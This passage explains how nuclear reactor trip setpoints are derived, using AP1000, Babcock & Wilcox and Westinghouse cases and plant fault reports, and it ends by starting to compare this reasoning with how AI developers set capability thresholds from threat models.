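If the variable keeps rising at a steady rate after it reaches the limit, the overshoot is that rate multiplied by the effective delay, the time until the falling rods stop the rise.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the fuel is safe as long as power never exceeds 121 per cent. In a slow event, power rises by 2 per cent of full power each second, and the effective delay is 1.5 seconds. The highest acceptable limit is

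121 − (2 × 1.5) = 118 per cent

Now add a faster event, in which power rises by 4 per cent a second with the same delay:

121 − (4 × 1.5) = 115 per cent

The same trip value must protect against both events, so the fast event sets the limit, which can be no higher than 115 per cent. A more precise analysis of the slow event would not raise the limit, even if it showed more margin. The designers could return the limit to 118 per cent by halving the delay to 0.75 seconds or by adding a separate trip on the rate of power increase to deal with the fast event.

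The subtraction works only if the criterion and the trip use the same variable, as they do for coolant pressure. The DNBR depends on more than power, and in the AP1000's rod withdrawals the fastest power surge was not the worst. Analysts therefore need the full simulation to set a limit that protects the fuel. For a variable that falls, such as coolant flow, the limit must exceed the criterion by at least the amount the variable drops after the trip.

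### The delay before the rods take effect

The delays in safety reports are shorter than the effective delay in the formula. They run from when the plant reaches the trip condition to when the rods are free to fall, covering the time for the instruments to respond, the trip breakers to open and the mechanisms to release the rods.

The AP1000 analyses then allow 2.47 seconds for the rods to fall about 85 per cent of the way, or 2.09 seconds if all the coolant pumps are already slowing down. The analysts also assume that an unusual xenon pattern has shifted most of the power to near the bottom of the core. Rods entering from the top therefore absorb few neutrons at first, and the power takes longer to start falling.

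Technicians must show during startup tests that the real instrument delays do not exceed those assumed in the analysis, and they repeat the response-time measurements periodically. A sensor that has become slower can use up the margin even if its setpoint is still correct.

### Trip values in two safety reports

*Accident Analyses* (2018), from the safety report of the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina, gives the trip values and delays for an older Westinghouse reactor. They are very close to the AP1000's. The pressures here are absolute, in pounds per square inch (psi), and are about 15 psi higher than the gauge pressures in the Summer report.

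| Trip | AP1000 limit | Delay (s) | Summer limit | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux | 118% of full power | 0.9 | 118% of full power | 0.5 |
| High neutron flux, low-power setting | 35% | 0.9 | 35% | 0.5 |
| High coolant pressure | 2,460 psi | 2.0 | 2,465 psi | 2.0 |
| Low coolant pressure | 1,800 psi | 2.0 | 1,790 psi | 2.0 |
| Low coolant flow | 87% of loop flow | 1.45 | 87% of loop flow | 1.0 |
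| Low steam generator level | 95,000 lb of water | 2.0 | 16.7% of instrument span | 2.0 |

One core produces 3,400 megawatts and the other 2,900, and the AP1000's flux trip has almost twice the delay. Yet both flux limits are 118 per cent, which would be unlikely if the designers had set each limit at the highest value its fuel could withstand. They probably kept a value that had worked before and checked it again.

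The *AP1000 Design Control Document* supports this reading, because its example calculation starts from the setpoint. The nominal setpoint is 109 per cent. The errors, as percentages of full power, are 2.0 for the heat balance, 7.8 for changes in the power pattern across the core, 2.0 for a permitted mismatch between the detectors and the heat balance, 0.84 for drift and 0.48 for temperature effects. Combined as independent errors, they give

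√(2.0² + 7.8² + 2.0² + 0.84² + 0.48²) ≈ 8.4

The highest power at which the trip should act is therefore about 117.4 per cent, which the designers evidently rounded up to 118. This sum does not take the fuel into account, so the transient analyses have to show that the fuel survives a trip at 118 per cent.

A limit that suits one reactor can be useless in another. NuScale's *US460 Generic Technical Specifications* covers a recent small reactor design with a design pressure of 2,200 psi. The reactor's pressure safety limit is 110 per cent of that, or 2,420 psi, so a high-pressure trip at the AP1000's 2,460 psi would act only after the limit had been passed.

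The US460's pressure protection nevertheless follows familiar reasoning, in that the high-pressure trip and the safety valves together must keep the peak pressure below 2,420 psi. NuScale sized the valves for a turbine trip at full power in which steam cannot bypass the turbine, and the analyses take no credit for the pressuriser spray or the reactor control system. The fuel criterion is again 95/95, but the trips must also prevent unstable coolant flow. The template puts the trip setpoints themselves in a manual that the owner controls.

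### Lowering a pressure trip after Three Mile Island

The high-pressure trip on reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), an American manufacturer, shows the possible effects of raising or lowering a trip value. All pressures here are gauge pressures.

Before 1979, a relief valve on the pressuriser of these plants opened at 2,255 psi, and the reactor tripped at 2,355 psi. In a mild upset, the valve released enough steam to keep the pressure below the trip point while the control system reduced reactor power to a level the plant could sustain. Operators call this power reduction a runback. One station had 47 successful runbacks in five and a half years, including 14 after the loss of a feedwater pump and 14 after a turbine trip or a loss of electrical load.

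On March 28, 1979, the relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stuck open, and the loss of coolant through it led to severe core damage. Less than four weeks later, in *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), the NRC told owners of B&W plants to make their relief valves less likely to open automatically. The owners had to consider new settings that would trip the reactor before the relief valve opened in any expected transient, without making the safety valves open more often.

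The plants reversed the order of the two settings:

| | Before 1979 | After 1979 | Proposed in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opens | 2,255 psi | 2,450 psi | 2,450 psi |
| Reactor trips on high pressure | 2,355 psi | 2,300 psi | 2,355 psi |

They also added an anticipatory trip, which shut down the reactor whenever the turbine tripped at 20 per cent power or more. In the formula, the criterion was now the valve's opening pressure, and 150 psi was available for overshoot and instrument error.

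The new settings kept the valve shut, but they also made runbacks much harder, and the loss of one of the two main feedwater pumps now nearly always ended in a trip. The frequency of high-pressure trips appeared unchanged because many upsets that would have caused one now set off the new anticipatory trips instead. With those included, trips from the same causes had about doubled.

### The argument for raising it again

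In *Justification for Raising Setpoint for Reactor Trip on High Pressure*, the B&W Owners Group (1985) asked to return the trip setpoint to 2,355 psi while leaving the relief valve setpoint at 2,450 psi. This would shrink the gap between them from 150 psi to 95 psi, so the group had to show that the pressure overshoot after a trip would stay within the smaller gap.

This analysis had better evidence than most trip analyses because the plants had tripped on high pressure about 65 times between 1980 and 1984. Engineers examined 47 high-pressure trips with usable records. The overshoot was 10 psi or less in 33 of them and above 40 psi in three, with a maximum of 51 psi.

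Two trips at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio show how rough it can be to estimate overshoot as rate times delay. In one, pressure rose at an average of 37 psi per second and overshot by 51 psi, which implies an effective delay of 1.4 seconds. In the other, it rose at only 10.6 psi per second but overshot by 49 psi, which implies a delay of 4.6 seconds. An analyst who applied the delay from the first trip to the second would have badly underestimated the overshoot, although the average rate may understate how fast the pressure was rising at the moment of the trip.

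All the records came from plants that tripped at 2,300 psi or slightly below. To see whether a higher trip would change the overshoot, the engineers simulated a turbine trip from full power without the anticipatory trip. The overshoot fell from 50 psi with the trip at 2,300 psi to 30 psi with the trip at 2,355 psi. It fell because the steam safety valves are about to open when the coolant reaches 2,355 psi, and the steam generators remove more heat once those valves open. The engineers took no credit for this reduction and kept the overshoots measured at 2,300 psi.

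They then estimated how often the relief valve would open. In each trial, a computer program gave random errors to the four pressure channels and raised the true pressure in steps of 2 psi until two channels signalled a trip. It added a random overshoot and checked whether the valve's own instruments would now open it. The engineers had planned to start at 2,300 psi and work up to 2,355 in steps of 5, but the valve never opened at the lower settings. They had to go above 2,355 to see how the risk grew:

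| Trip setting | Simulated valve openings |
|---|---|
| 2,355 psi | 1 |
| 2,365 psi | 55 |
| 2,375 psi | 1,485 |

The result at 2,355 psi came from 100,000 trials. The NRC allowed the valve to open in up to 5 per cent of high-pressure trips. If the other two runs were the same size, even 2,375 psi would have met this limit, with the valve opening about 1.5 per cent of the time.

Some settings above 2,355 psi would therefore also have met this criterion. The attraction of 2,355 psi was that it had been the original design value, so the analyses in the plants' safety reports still applied. A higher setting would also have led to more valve openings. With 1.86 high-pressure trips per reactor-year, a setting of 2,375 psi would add about 0.028 valve openings a year to the 0.081 expected from all other causes, an increase of about a third. A setting of 2,355 psi would add about 0.00002.

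### What the owners stood to gain

Raising the trip by 55 psi gives operators more time to respond to slow upsets. If pressure is climbing at 1 or 2 psi per second, they gain roughly 30 seconds to a minute to switch away from a failed instrument or start the pressuriser spray. The engineers judged that 12 of the 47 high-pressure trips had a good chance of being avoided this way, though they acknowledged that nobody could be certain.

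Another 12 trips had followed turbine trips at 40 per cent power or less. A separate B&W study had found that, with the pressure trip at 2,355 psi, the reactor could keep running through a turbine trip from 40 per cent power. Avoiding these 12 trips would therefore also require raising the power threshold for the anticipatory trip. Without all 24 trips, each plant would have averaged 4.6 trips a year instead of 5.3. The group projected a future reduction of about 10 per cent.

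Fewer trips would mean more electricity, but the owners also argued that they would improve safety, because each trip puts demands on safety systems and subjects equipment to another cycle of changing temperature and pressure. The NRC staff agreed that every trip challenges the plant's safety systems and that fewer trips would contribute to safety, in an evaluation that Pastis (1986) forwarded in *Acceptance of Babcock & Wilcox Topical Reports BAW-1890 and BAW-1893*. The staff accepted 2,355 psi in April 1986 and asked the owners to report any significant departure from the study's assumptions as the plants gained experience at the new setting.

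### How far to trust one opening in 100,000

The simulation produced only one opening at 2,355 psi, so the estimate would be imprecise even if every input were right. The estimate also depends heavily on rare, large overshoots, and 47 trips provide little evidence about them. The engineers fitted a falling curve to the data and cut it off at 60 psi, just above the largest recorded overshoot. But if 6 per cent of all trips overshot by more than 60 psi, a sample of 47 would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none of them.

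An earlier study, from 1981, shows how much the shape of the curve matters. It used a bell curve with a mean of 26.6 psi and a standard deviation of 27.5 psi, because the relief valve had already opened in the trips it studied and the engineers had to estimate what would have happened with the valve shut. Under that curve, about 0.6 per cent of overshoots would exceed the 95 psi gap, before any allowance for instrument error. That is several hundred times the newer estimate of 1 in 100,000, so the newer estimate does not hold under the 1981 curve. It is still well below 5 per cent, so the case for 2,355 psi holds even under this much more pessimistic view of the overshoot.

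The B&W Owners Group and the NRC staff also disagreed about how often an open valve would cause a small loss-of-coolant accident. The group estimated 2.5 such accidents in 10,000 reactor-years from all causes of valve opening, and gave the NRC's limit as 1 in 1,000. The staff assumed that the valve fails to close 2 times in 100, which gave 1.6 accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. This exceeded the limit the group had quoted, but the evaluation Pastis forwarded found it acceptable because it fell within the range a 1975 risk study had given for small breaks. The disagreement hardly affected the choice of trip setting, since nearly all the expected openings came from causes other than the trip setting, mainly operators deliberately opening the valve as their procedures directed.

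### Too low or too high

A limit that is too high can fail in ways that the simple subtraction does not show. Metropolitan Edison's *High Pressure Trip and Pressurizer Code Safety Valve Settings* (1978), written before the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2, proposed a still higher trip for Unit 1, with a setpoint of 2,405 psi. It justified the setpoint with an analysis that assumed a trip at 2,450 psi, which allowed 45 psi for instrument error, and safety valves that opened at 2,545 psi.

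The pressure trip and safety valve settings have to change together. In reviewing a request to raise both, NRC staff explained that if only the trip setting is raised, the valves may open first. They could then hold the pressure below the trip setting while the reactor kept running and the pressuriser filled with water. Once there was no steam left to compress, the pressure could exceed the safety limit of 2,750 psi.

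A limit that is too low causes smaller harms much more often. Neither the owners nor the NRC staff put a number on the safety benefit of avoiding a trip, but the smallest benefit that would justify the change can be calculated from their figures. A 10 per cent reduction avoids about 0.5 trips per plant per year and adds about 0.00002 valve openings, so the change is worthwhile if an unnecessary trip does more than about one thirty-thousandth as much harm as a valve opening. With the older bell curve, the change adds about 0.012 openings a year, and the break-even point rises to about one forty-fifth. Since most openings end with the valve closing again, the higher trip still looks like the better choice, but by a much smaller margin.

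Chapter 15 analyses do not normally include this comparison. They set only an upper bound on a rising trip variable, and a designer could satisfy them with a trip so low that the plant hardly ran. The lower bound comes from normal operation:

highest value in normal operation + instrument error < analytical limit ≤ criterion − largest overshoot

AP1000 designers study the lower bound separately by simulating the control systems during ordinary manoeuvres, including sudden load changes of 10 per cent and even the loss of the plant's whole electrical load. They apply instrument errors in the direction that brings the plant closer to a trip, whereas the accident analyses apply them in the direction that delays the trip.

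If the two bounds cross, no trip value satisfies both, and the designers have to change the plant or accept that some manageable upsets will end in a trip. The B&W owners accepted such trips for large upsets. With the relief valve set above the trip value, they could not expect to regain all the runback capability their plants had before 1979.

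## A worked derivation: the overtemperature and overpower trips of Westinghouse reactors

A high-pressure trip has one fixed limit, but some trips need a limit that changes with plant conditions. Westinghouse reactors have two such trips, and both use the coolant's temperature rise, ΔT, as a measure of power. The overpower trip keeps the centre of the fuel pellets from melting. The overtemperature trip prevents DNB, and its limit on ΔT falls when the coolant gets hotter or loses pressure.

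Electronic circuits continuously recalculate both setpoints in each channel, and the reactor trips when ΔT exceeds a setpoint in two channels. *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1977) explains how Westinghouse derived the analytical limits behind these setpoints. The NRC asked for a description of the method in early 1975 and accepted the report in April 1986.

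### The overpower limit

Analysts first propose an overpower limit, typically 118 per cent of full power, and then check whether any of the fuel could melt before the trip acts. Melting depends on local heating, so they calculate the peak linear heat rate, which is the heat per foot of rod at the hottest point in the core. Fuel may melt at about 23 kilowatts per foot in assemblies with 16 or 17 rods on a side, and at about 21 in older assemblies with 14 or 15.

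The analysts simulate two kinds of malfunction. In the first, control rods withdraw by mistake while the boron concentration stays the same, and power rises to 118 per cent. In the second, the boron concentration changes by mistake and the control rods move in or out to hold the power constant, which can shift much of the power towards one end of the core. The core model omits the restraining effect of rising temperatures on the chain reaction.

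For each simulated state, the analysts calculate

peak linear heat rate = average linear heat rate at full power × peaking factor × power level

where the power level is a fraction of full power. The peaking factor is the ratio of the hottest point to the average. It combines the distribution of power along the core with the extra power of the hottest rod at each height, and it includes two safety factors of 1.05 and 1.03.

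A rough calculation shows how much margin this leaves. Ellenberger and colleagues describe a plant that produces 2,652 megawatts from 157 assemblies. Each assembly of this type has 264 fuel rods, and the core is 12 feet high, so the rods produce an average of about 5.3 kilowatts per foot. At 118 per cent power, the average is 6.3. The hottest point would reach 23 kilowatts per foot only if its power were about 3.7 times the average.

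If a simulated peak exceeds the melting value, the analysts can either propose a limit below 118 per cent or add a penalty that lowers the limit only when the power is concentrated at one end of the core. Westinghouse normally chose the penalty, which leaves the full 118 per cent available while the power is evenly spread. The newer assemblies needed no penalty because every result was well below 23 kilowatts per foot.

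The plant measures ΔT, so the analysts have to convert 118 per cent power into a temperature rise. Power and temperature rise are not exactly proportional, because the density and heat capacity of water change with temperature. In the published example, full-power ΔT is 61.6°F (34.2°C), and the overpower limit at the normal average temperature is 115.59 per cent of that, or 71.2°F. The limit stays at this value when the water is cooler than normal and falls by about 0.11 percentage points for each degree Fahrenheit above normal.

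### Combinations of power, temperature and pressure

DNB depends on coolant temperature and pressure as well as power, so the overtemperature derivation begins by mapping the conditions the core can tolerate. For a given pressure and power, the analysts find the highest core inlet temperature at which the minimum DNBR is at least 1.30 and the water does not boil in the hot leg, the pipe that carries it from the vessel to the steam generator.

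The calculation needs a reference distribution of power. Along the length of each rod, Westinghouse assumed a symmetrical hump, called a chopped cosine, that peaks at 1.55 times the average. The hottest rod also typically produces 1.55 times as much power as the average rod when the reactor is at or above full power. At lower power the control rods may be further into the core and distort the distribution more, so this second factor rises:

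hot-rod factor = 1.55 × [1 + 0.2 × (1 − P)]

where P is the fraction of full power. At half power the factor is about 1.71.

The analysts also assume less cooling than the plant probably has. They start with a coolant flow about 5 per cent below the best estimate, assume that 4.5 per cent of it bypasses the fuel, and reduce the flow into the hottest assembly by another 5 per cent. Together,

0.95 × 0.955 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

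so the hottest assembly gets only about 86 per cent of an equal share of the best-estimate flow.

The THINC computer program then finds the permissible inlet temperature at intervals of 10 to 20 per cent power. The analysts check both channels between four fuel rods and channels beside a control rod guide tube, since either kind may reach the limit first. They also cap the steam content at the top of the hottest channel at 15 per cent, because the DNB correlation may not be valid above that. The DNBR limit is usually stricter than the steam limit.

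Boiling in the hot leg begins when

heat content of inlet water + power ÷ flow = heat content of water at its boiling point

with heat content measured per pound of water. This limit protects the measurement rather than the fuel. Boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter, so ΔT would stop rising with power and the trip would no longer detect an increase.

The analysts repeat the search for at least four pressures between the low-pressure and high-pressure trips. For the published plant, the pressures range from 1,775 to 2,400 pounds per square inch (psi). Each pressure gives a line of power against inlet temperature, and these lines are the core thermal limits.

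### From core limits to a trip equation

The core thermal limits use inlet temperature, but the trip uses ΔT and the average of the inlet and outlet temperatures. The analysts know the power, pressure, flow and inlet temperature at every point on the limits, so they can calculate the outlet temperature and then

ΔT = outlet temperature − inlet temperature

average temperature = (outlet temperature + inlet temperature) ÷ 2

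In the published example, water at full power enters the vessel at 551.4°F and leaves at 613.0°F, so ΔT is 61.6°F and the average temperature is 582.2°F.

This conversion remains from a design made for older instruments. According to Sisk (2009), in *AP1000 COL Standard Technical Report Submittal of APP-GW-GLR-137, Revision 0*, the trips date from 1966–68, when Westinghouse proposed a circuit of four temperature sensors that measured ΔT and average temperature directly. This avoided the error from subtracting two separately measured temperatures. Instruments soon improved, and engineers discovered that uneven temperatures across the hot leg caused larger errors than the subtraction did. By then, Westinghouse had built the protection system around ΔT and average temperature.

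The overtemperature trip need not cover every possible state of the plant, because the overpower trip caps the power, the two pressure trips limit the range of pressures, and the steam generators' safety valves cap the temperature. When these valves open, they keep the secondary water from getting much hotter, and the primary water can exceed that temperature only by the difference needed to drive heat across the tubes.

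The remaining region has four corners, where the core limits for the highest and lowest pressures meet the overpower line and the safety valve line. The limits curve between the corners, but the designers wanted an equation that simple analogue circuits could evaluate. They chose the equation of a plane, in which ΔT varies linearly with average temperature and pressure.

Three points determine a plane, so the four corners give four candidate planes. The analysts test each at intermediate pressures and reject any that would allow a ΔT above the core limits. Usually two pass, and the analysts choose the one that leaves more room for normal operation. Because the plane has to stay on the safe side of curved limits, the trip sometimes acts earlier than is needed to protect the fuel.

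The AP1000's digital system looks up the permissible power in a table indexed by pressure and inlet temperature, instead of using the plane. The table's entries come from the core limits, with an allowance for instrument error subtracted. Sisk reports that an earlier version of this system had run satisfactorily at the Temelín plant in the Czech Republic since 2000.

### The published numbers

The overtemperature limit, as a percentage of full-power ΔT, is

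limit = K₁ − K₂ × L(T − 582.2) + K₃ × (P − 2,235) − f(ΔI)

The terms are:

- K₁ is 121.58, the limit at normal temperature and pressure.
- T is the average coolant temperature in °F, and K₂ is 0.9476 per °F.
- P is the pressure in the pressuriser in psi (gauge), and K₃ is 0.0671 per psi.
- L is lead-lag compensation, which temporarily exaggerates a change in temperature to make up for delays in the pipes and sensors.
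- f(ΔI) is the penalty for power concentrated at one end of the core.

Suppose the temperature has settled at 10°F above normal, the pressure is 100 psi below normal, and there is no penalty. Then

limit = 121.58 − 9.48 − 6.71 ≈ 105.4 per cent

To allow for errors, Westinghouse subtracted 9.57 points from the overtemperature limit and 7.22 from the overpower limit, which gives setpoints of 112.01 and 108.37 at normal conditions. The same subtractions apply when conditions change:

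| Average temperature | Pressure | Overtemperature limit | Overtemperature setpoint | Overpower limit | Overpower setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 121.6 | 112.0 | 115.6 | 108.4 |
| 10°F high | Normal | 112.1 | 102.5 | 114.5 | 107.3 |
| Normal | 100 psi low | 114.9 | 105.3 | 115.6 | 108.4 |
| 10°F high | 100 psi low | 105.4 | 95.8 | 114.5 | 107.3 |

At normal conditions, the overpower trip has the lower setpoint, so it would act first if power rose. At normal pressure, the overtemperature setpoint becomes the lower one once the average temperature is about 4.4°F above normal. In the last row, the overtemperature setpoint is below 100 per cent, so a reactor at full power would already have tripped.

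The error allowances cover the heat balance, the temperature and pressure measurements, and the electronics. Westinghouse added the individual errors instead of combining them statistically. The NRC accepted this method because Westinghouse had checked it against statistical calculations for several plants and found it conservative. Flow has no separate allowance because the analysis already assumes a minimum flow.

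The turbine automatically reduces its load at a further setting 3 percentage points below each trip setpoint, which gives the plant a chance to recover without a trip. At normal conditions, this happens at 109.01 per cent for overtemperature and 105.37 per cent for overpower.

### The penalty for lopsided power

The overtemperature trip also has to allow for the way power is distributed along the core. Detectors outside the vessel measure the neutron flux beside the upper and lower halves. The difference between their calibrated signals is ΔI:

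ΔI = upper signal − lower signal

To measure the effect of an uneven power distribution, the analysts use standard power shapes, chosen as the most limiting from a large set of three-dimensional core calculations. For each shape, they adjust the power in THINC until the minimum DNBR is exactly 1.30. They do this at two inlet temperatures, corresponding to 118 and 80 per cent power, and plot the permissible power against the power imbalance between the two halves of the core.

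The lower edge of the plotted points has a flat middle, called the deadband, and slopes down on both sides. The penalty f(ΔI) is zero within the deadband and increases linearly outside it. For plants that need an overpower penalty, analysts derive one of the same form from peak linear heat rates instead of DNBRs.

Westinghouse kept the actual DNB results confidential, so here is an invented example. Suppose the permissible power starts to fall at a ΔI of +10 per cent, and the limit must then drop by 1.5 points for each further point of ΔI. For the overpower penalty, Westinghouse allowed for a 3-point error in measuring ΔI by narrowing the deadband on both sides. With the same allowance here, the penalty starts at +7. At a ΔI of +15,

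f(ΔI) = (15 − 7) × 1.5 = 12 points

and the overtemperature setpoint at normal conditions falls from 112 to 100 per cent.

The penalty is based on the standard shapes, so if an upset produces a shape worse than any of them, the trip could act too late even though every instrument is working correctly.

### Five transients in a combined model

Westinghouse had chosen the standard shapes several years before the report, when operators ran the plants differently. Since 1974 the company had been introducing constant axial offset control, under which operators prevent the largest xenon swings by keeping ΔI within a specified band during normal operation. Ellenberger and colleagues therefore checked the standard shapes against new calculations.

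They joined two existing programs. LOFTRAN simulates the plant's pipes, steam generators and control systems, and TWINKLE simulates the chain reaction and the changing distribution of power in the core. The joint model was too expensive to run from every possible starting state. The team first used a simpler core model to find the xenon patterns, rod positions and power levels that led to the lowest DNBRs, then ran the joint model from those states. The five transients were:

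- A bank of control rods withdraws while the reactor is at power.
- The boron becomes diluted while the rods are under manual control.
- The boron concentration rises or falls while the rods automatically hold the power steady.
- A turbine valve opens fully, which can raise the demand for steam to about 105 per cent of full power.
- The steam flow suddenly increases by 10 per cent.

Each run started with the usual bounding errors in power, temperature and pressure. The analysts disabled both ΔT trips, so a transient continued until another trip stopped it or the plant settled. The runs could therefore reach more severe conditions than the plant should reach with all its trips working. In one published run, which started at 52 per cent power near the end of a fuel cycle, power shifted towards the top of the core as the control rods withdrew.

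The NRC concluded that f(ΔI) reduced the permissible power by at least as much as the simulated shapes required, and that the study covered enough transients, core designs and stages of the fuel cycle. The allowance for the hottest rod had also proved conservative for 50 different rod insertions in nearly 30 plants.

Westinghouse considered the method applicable to all its plants with these trips, but the NRC limited its recommendation to plants that operate under constant axial offset control. Any change that might affect the power distribution would require a new check of the standard shapes. New fuel or a wider operating band could therefore invalidate f(ΔI) even if the DNBR criterion and the form of the trip equation stayed the same.

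The comparison is good evidence that the standard shapes were severe enough within Westinghouse's models. It is weaker evidence about real cores, because an error in the nuclear data or the DNB calculation could affect both sides of the comparison. This NRC review also did not cover the computer programs. Outsiders cannot judge the size of the margin, because Westinghouse removed the main results from the public version. In an affidavit that the NRC filed with the report, Westinghouse argued that competitors could use the data to verify their own methods.

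### Fuel that shrank in the reactor

A problem with the overpower derivation had emerged before Westinghouse documented it for the NRC. Uranium dioxide pellets contain tiny pores, and in some fuel these closed during operation, making the pellets denser and smaller. Chubb, Hott and colleagues (1975) report in *The Influence of Fuel Microstructure on In-Pile Densification* that early in 1972 this densification was confirmed as the cause of gaps in the pellet columns of several pressurised water reactors.

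According to letters in the NRC's archive, the owner of the Ginna reactor in New York State found abnormal fuel while refuelling in May 1972. It did not have enough new assemblies to replace the defective ones, so it proposed to keep using them. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked for more information and then allowed interim operation under added conditions. According to NRC records, the findings at Ginna led the Commission's staff to issue a technical report on densification that November.

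Densification affects the trip limits in several ways. When a column of pellets gets shorter, each remaining foot produces more heat. The gap between pellet and cladding widens, so heat escapes less easily and the pellet gets hotter. Global Nuclear Fuel's *Densification Testing* lists both effects, along with local peaks in power. Coolant pressure can also collapse unsupported cladding into a gap in the pellet column.

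Westinghouse multiplied the peaking factor by a "power spike factor" that increased with height in the core. Here is what such a factor can do, again with invented numbers. Suppose the average linear heat rate is 7 kilowatts per foot, the peaking factor is 2.5, and the fuel melts at 21. At 118 per cent power, the peak is

7 × 2.5 × 1.18 ≈ 20.7

which is acceptable. A spike factor of 1.05 raises it to 21.7, and the fuel could melt. The analysts would have to lower the limit to about 114 per cent or restrict operation so that the peaking factor stayed lower.

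Westinghouse did both. At some plants, particularly those where analysts predicted that cladding would collapse, the increase was so large that Westinghouse had to reduce the 118 per cent value or restrict the use of part-length control rods, which operators used to shape the power along the core. The penalties for lopsided power also became steeper, most of all for power near the top, where the spike factor was largest. Westinghouse eventually reset f(ΔI) at all its operating plants, and their technical specifications changed to match.

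Once engineers knew the pellets were shrinking, they could account for it by adding one factor to the peak heat calculation and repeating the remaining steps. But the calculation could not have revealed the shrinkage, and the old limits looked just as well supported as before until someone examined used fuel. Manufacturers later learned to make more stable pellets, and *A review of irradiation-induced densification in uranium dioxide fuel* predicted that the problem would disappear from light water reactors.

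### Slower temperature signals at Robinson

The Robinson plant shows how a trip can become too slow even though its equation stays the same. In 1988 its owner removed the small bypass pipes that had carried coolant past the temperature sensors. The old sensors sat directly in the coolant, while the new ones sat inside thermowells, protective metal tubes that take time to warm up.

Gottula repeated the analysis with a lag of 4.0 seconds for the thermowell and sensor, and a delay of 0.75 seconds for the electronics, the trip breakers and the release of the control rods. K₁ was 124 per cent, including uncertainties. The calculations started at 2,346 megawatts, 2 per cent above the plant's licensed power. The DNBR stayed just above its limit, so the existing trip equation appeared adequate.

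Three years later, the owner's staff found that the analysis had left out a delay in the electronics. Baucom and Chambers (1991), in *Licensee Event Report 91-009*, explain that the modules that calculated ΔT and average temperature contained capacitors to filter out electrical noise, and these slowed the signals by up to 2 seconds. Measured lags ranged from 1.05 to 1.8 seconds, so each module's lag alone exceeded the 0.75 seconds that Gottula had allowed for all the electronics, breakers and rod release together.

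The owner declared all three overtemperature channels inoperable at noon on August 16, 1991, and shut the reactor down that evening. Technicians removed the capacitors, and the channels were back in service less than two days later. The filters predated the sensor change, but the company that designed the change had apparently never made clear that they had to be removed. The owner's reviews had missed them too.

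An extra 2 seconds of delay could matter when the calculated margin is so small. In Gottula's slow rod withdrawal, the delay would have added about 4 pcm of reactivity to the 53 pcm already added when the plant reached the trip setpoint. In the loss of load, it would probably have done more harm, because the power was still rising when the rods began to fall.

The fuel supplier nevertheless found, in a preliminary review, that the fuel would have stayed above its DNBR limit. It replaced the assumed coolant flow with the actual flow during the two fuel cycles concerned, and used actual or licensed values for the effect of water temperature on the chain reaction. Conservative inputs had therefore left enough margin to cover an error nobody had anticipated. This was partly luck, because the original analysis had not reserved that margin for slow electronics, and another owner might already have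 used it to justify higher power.

### A setpoint that stopped falling

Engineers at the McGuire plant in North Carolina found a different fault in July 1991, while adjusting the overtemperature trip for a new load of fuel. The average-temperature signal passed through an amplifier whose output could not exceed 10 volts. They had set its gain, the factor by which it multiplies a signal, too high. Once the output reached 10 volts, the setpoint stopped falling even if the water got hotter.

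According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991), this happened at about 597°F at McGuire and 592°F at Catawba, although the circuit was supposed to work up to 630°F. The fault had existed since 1983 at McGuire and since startup at Catawba. Duke Power, which owned both plants, replaced resistors in the circuits within two days of telling the NRC. Later that month, Commonwealth Edison reported similar conditions at its Byron and Braidwood plants.

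Duke introduced the error when it changed the trip equation. McGuire's original K₂ was 1.33 per cent per °F, and Westinghouse had scaled the amplifier correctly for it. A new analysis for a different type of fuel raised K₂ to 2.22, which makes the setpoint fall faster as the water warms. When Duke's engineers rescaled the circuit to match, they raised the gain above 1, and the amplifier could then reach its maximum output within the required temperature range.

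The size of the error follows from K₂. At a steady 607°F, McGuire's setpoint would have been

10 × 2.22 ≈ 22 points

too high. During a rapid temperature rise, the amplifier could reach its maximum even sooner, because lead-lag compensation exaggerates the change. The change in K₂ was meant to protect the new fuel, but at high temperatures the plant did not get the full protection.

Westinghouse and the NRC disagreed about how serious this was. Liparuto (1992), in *Westinghouse Response to the NRC Inspection Report on the Overtemperature K2 Scaling*, argued that it was not a substantial safety hazard because other trips would still shut the reactor down. The overtemperature trip also still worked at lower temperatures and responded to pressure and ΔI. But Liparuto acknowledged that some events might violate the DNBR limit.

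Westinghouse's general analysis showed that the DNBR could fall below 1.3 but not below 1.0. A DNBR of 1.0 still leaves a roughly even chance of DNB on the hottest rod. In July 1992, a month after Liparuto's letter, the NRC warned in *Information Notice 91-52, Supplement 1* (1992) that the analysis might not cover the worst conditions at every affected plant.

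## How AI developers derive capability thresholds from threat models

Westinghouse could calculate how a fault would damage fuel, but AI developers mostly have to describe in words how a model could lead to harm. Such a description, called a threat model, lays out a path from an AI capability to a specified harm. Developers use threat models to choose capability thresholds, the levels of capability at which their own rules require new safeguards or a halt.

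These rules appear in documents called frontier AI frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen firms had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

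### From a harm to a test

The frameworks differ in detail, but the reasoning behind a threshold generally goes like this:

1. Name an outcome that would be intolerable.
2. Describe the paths by which people, or an AI system itself, could bring it about.
3. Find the step that now stops most of those who might try.
4. State the capability that would remove this obstacle.
5. Choose tests that can stand in for that capability.

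OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum describes how some analysts start with a disaster and ask how AI might help cause it, while others start with a capability and ask how someone might misuse it. The analysts consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies.

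The third and fourth steps turn the path into a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths.

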